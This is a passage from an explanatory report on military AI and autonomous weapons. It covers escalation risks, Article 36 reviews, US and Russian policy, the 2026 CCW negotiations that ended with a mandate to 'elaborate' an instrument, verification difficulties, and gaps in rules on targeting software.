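AI could also help prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. If satellites and drones watch a border continuously, software can help distinguish a routine exercise from preparations for an attack. Lin-Greenberg discusses "deterrence by detection", the theory that a state is less likely to attack if it knows that others will notice its forces gathering. But detection doesn't always prevent an attack. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though the United States had publicly warned of the build-up around the country for months.

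Better detection may even frighten a nuclear power that relies on hiding its missiles. Suppose it has *n* mobile launchers and an enemy has the same independent chance *d* of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

*d*ⁿ.

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 8%, and on average 2.5 launchers survive. With a 99% chance for each, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 61%. An attacker would need almost perfect information to feel safe. But the owner of the launchers does not know how good that information is, and may scatter them or prepare to fire earlier. Experts convened by RAND raised this fear in 2018, Defense One reported.

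### What has been seen outside simulations

| Mechanism | Evidence from real crises |
|---|---|
| Decisions too fast for diplomacy | No documented case of AI outpacing diplomacy between states |
| Interacting automatic systems | Known from financial markets, but not from war |
| False warnings | Several, mostly without AI |
| Lower political cost of using force | Some evidence, but hard to separate from other motives |
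| Attacks on systems with a nuclear role | Seen in war, so far without nuclear escalation |

The best-known false warning came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. The closest recent case involving AI is the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which a human also caught in a late check.

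Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to support using drones than crewed aircraft. The research does not show that any particular conflict would have been avoided without drones. Russian drones have also entered NATO countries without starting a war.

Ukraine has tested Acton's argument. In May 2024 its drones attacked a radar near Armavir in southern Russia that gives early warning of nuclear missiles. Russia's published policy at the time listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and American officials reportedly told Ukraine they were concerned. A year later, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb hit nuclear-capable bombers that Russia was also using to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. Ukraine has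 no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think the attacks were preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike.

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test because both countries have nuclear weapons. After Indian air strikes on 7 May, both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border. On 10 May India struck air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and the two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day. The drones may have let each government retaliate without risking pilots, or they may have been a step towards the attacks on the bases, and the sequence of events fits both explanations.

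A separate RAND study concludes that individual technologies usually make it possible for deterrence to fail but are not the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several combine. India and Pakistan were already fighting over an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Drones gave them another way to fight, and missiles that could reach an air base beside a nuclear headquarters made a misunderstanding more dangerous.

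## What rules govern autonomous weapons and military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or military AI. The general law of armed conflict applies to both, and some states also have their own policies, which they can change. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They decided instead to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding, and an expert group is to report back in 2028.

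### Legal reviews of new weapons

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind whoever uses a weapon, whatever software the weapon runs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviewers tested.

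Article 36 works best for weapons that stay the same. A bomb that passed its review ten years ago still has the same warhead and fuse, but a drone's recognition software may change every week. If a weapon makes serious errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, reviewers need about 3/*p* tests without an error. For a rate of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 tests. If the developer retrains the software every week and the reviewers start again each time, they need about 156,000 tests a year. They could simulate most of these, but a simulation contains only the decoys and weather that its designers thought of.

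Retraining adjusts many of a model's internal numbers at once, so testing only the part that changed, though quicker, could miss new errors. For example, extra training on snow could make the model worse at telling buses from troop carriers. The legal assessment can also change while the software stays the same, such as when an army moves a drone from open desert to a city.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. The armed force that wants the update would presumably judge what is significant. A stricter arrangement would let developers fix navigation faults without a new review but require one before they add a type of target. Reviewers would also need test images that the developers had never seen,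 to catch unintended changes.

### American and Russian policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. A commander can meet its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals if the military need is urgent. Developers have to retest a weapon after changes, and it needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

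In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by early September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that no new version was public by late September. The revision seems more likely to loosen the approval process than to tighten it, because Trump told the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Congress could also set limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but its approval alone does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

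Russia also endorses human control, but in much less detail. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate calls human control important for complying with the law, says each state should decide what form it takes, and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. By that standard, Russia could describe the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia as under human control, because its operators reportedly chose the gas station in advance.

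The American directive also lets the state that uses a weapon judge what is "appropriate". However, it names the officials who must approve a weapon and the tests it must pass, so legislators and journalists can compare the Pentagon's conduct with these requirements.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others. The expert group's December 2025 draft follows this pattern. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission through learning.

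The draft's definition covers weapons that "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters. This would make it harder to argue that a weapon is only semi-autonomous because its operator described the targets beforehand.

The bans add little to existing law, which already forbids attacks that nobody can direct at a military objective. The restrictions would add more, but the draft mostly introduces them with "should". Even in a binding treaty, a state could treat that wording as advice. The ICRC has proposed a stronger first tier since 2021, which would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The two versions would treat some weapons differently:

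| Weapon | December 2025 draft | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic gun, used against missiles | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
| A drone that searches for enemy radars | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
| The quadcopters reportedly sent to destroy everything they met near Bakhmut | Banned if the users could not anticipate and limit the effects | Banned, because they would attack people |
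| A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | Not covered | Not covered |

The CCW already regulates mines in this way. Its 1996 rules require that at most one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery still work after 120 days. States can therefore agree on precise technical limits for a weapon that no one controls after release, though testing a drone's targeting decisions is harder than measuring how long a mine stays active.

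### What disappeared in September

In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) supported draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that these requirements and the ban on unforeseeable effects put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. On the last day of the group's talks, American and Russian diplomats had the wording on predictability and reliability removed, along with references to ethics, according to the *Post* report that 谭 relays. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists another deletion, a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

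The changes came in a closed meeting. The *Post* reported that each of the two countries had about ten lawyers working on the text, and that smaller delegations could not keep up. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's directive. The United States may have wanted to stay free to revise those provisions, or it may object to other countries limiting its weapons even when it agrees with the limits.

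The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute but still wanted to negotiate from what remained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that over 70 states supported negotiating from the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. That count came out on the last day of talks, so it mostly reflects support for the earlier draft.

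### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the first day Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued in informal meetings.

A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, names seven states that wanted to finish negotiations within a year, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico.

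The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold supports a treaty, but the account gives the wording at each stage:

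| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
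| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" to the end. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference adopted the final version before dawn on 21 November. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

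Opinions of the result differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold calls the process non-committal, since Russia or the United States can veto any later move towards binding rules.

The wording gives the Swiss view some support. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the group's previous task was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, whereas its new task is to write the instrument itself. The new mandate's verb, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty either. The General Assembly used it in 2019 to start work on a Russian-sponsored cybercrime convention, which it adopted in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, while this one leaves the legal status open. Løvold's concern about the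 veto therefore matters more than the choice of verb.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as other states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could finish sooner, but the United States, Russia and China never joined those two treaties and would probably not join this one.

### The case against new law

Opponents argue that existing law is sufficient. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said at the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Existing law does apply, but it does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. Austria fears that states will answer such questions in many different ways. A specific rule can settle such disputes even when a general one exists. For example, the CCW banned blinding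 lasers in 1995, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

A second objection is that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. This was a serious problem in 2018, when China supported a ban but narrowly defined the weapons as ones that cannot be switched off and can learn by themselves, which hardly any army would want. The objection is weaker now that the expert group has agreed on a description by consensus, although a treaty could still exclude certain types.

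The third objection, that rivals may cheat, is the most serious. If jamming cuts every drone's link, an army that keeps a person in control may lose to one that does not. Fear can also drive states out of a treaty, as in 2025, when five NATO members that border Russia decided to leave the mine-ban treaty. A narrow ban on weapons that a state can't control or that often hit the wrong target is more likely to survive a war than a broad ban, because states would lose less by giving up those weapons.

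### Can anyone check?

Inspectors could count nuclear missiles and measure them with instruments, but no comparable instrument can show whether a drone will wait for its operator's approval. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

Drones that identify targets on their own may need approval only because their unit has a rule requiring it, as with Ukraine's Hornets. A technician could change such a drone's settings hours after an inspector examined it. The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, which would reveal any later change to that copy. But the army would have to give a foreign inspector access to its weapons, and it could keep another copy of the software elsewhere. Banning the small computers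 these drones use would be impractical because they cost a few hundred dollars and also run civilian machines.

Some limits can be checked by examining a drone's hardware. For example, a drone with a 20-minute battery cannot search a forest for six hours. A rule requiring a working communications link would be easier to check than one requiring human judgement, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop. But an antenna does not prove that anyone was using the link, and the enemy may have jammed it.

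Investigators can also examine a weapon after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's evidence came from wreckage and computer code. Wreckage can expose a violation, but only after people have died, and the side that finds it is usually the accused side's enemy.

A treaty can work without inspections if states have little to gain from cheating. The blinding-laser ban has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban, which also has no inspectors. Autonomous drones are already more useful in war than blinding lasers were, so the Soviet case is the more worrying comparison.

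Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness. Rivals could, for example, announce exercises with autonomous boats or agree on how such boats should behave near crewed ships. Neither side would have to reveal its code, and each could see whether the other's boats kept their distance.

### Promises without legal force

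States have made several political commitments on military AI:

| Measure | Support | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without Russia or China | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing and the ability to switch systems off |
| Summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 states in 2024, including the United States; 35 of 85 in 2026, without the United States or China | Human responsibility, training and testing |
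| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | 156 states | Asks the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, by the American account |

Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted the resolution's wording on negotiation, but the Assembly cannot compel the CCW's parties to negotiate. The declaration is the most detailed of these texts and resembles the Pentagon's directive. Its final version left out an earlier commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

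The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is narrow but clear, and both governments published it. The 2026 understanding is broader and much less certain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only switches the system on.

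### Why targeting software escapes most rules

The CCW talks cover only autonomous weapons, so software such as Maven falls outside them as long as a person approves each target, even if the approval takes only a few seconds. The Pentagon's directive has the same gap. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates high-risk civilian systems, exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 36 might apply to software that recommends targets, because it covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. Lawyers disagree on whether such software qualifies. If it does, reviewers would have to decide which tools need review, since a map or a spreadsheet can also help an officer choose a target. The political declaration and the REAIM texts cover such software but are not legally binding.

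States also have little incentive to close this gap. Many more armed forces use decision-support software than weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and limits on this software would affect their intelligence work, which they prefer to keep secret. Strict rules that cover only autonomous weapons could make the problem worse by encouraging armies to add a hurried human approval so that a system no longer counts as autonomous.

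A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target. The general duty to verify targets applied, but it does not specify what a reviewer must check. A rule for decision-support systems could require recent, independent evidence and a written record for each target. Investigators could enforce that rule without inspecting code if the army gave them the records.
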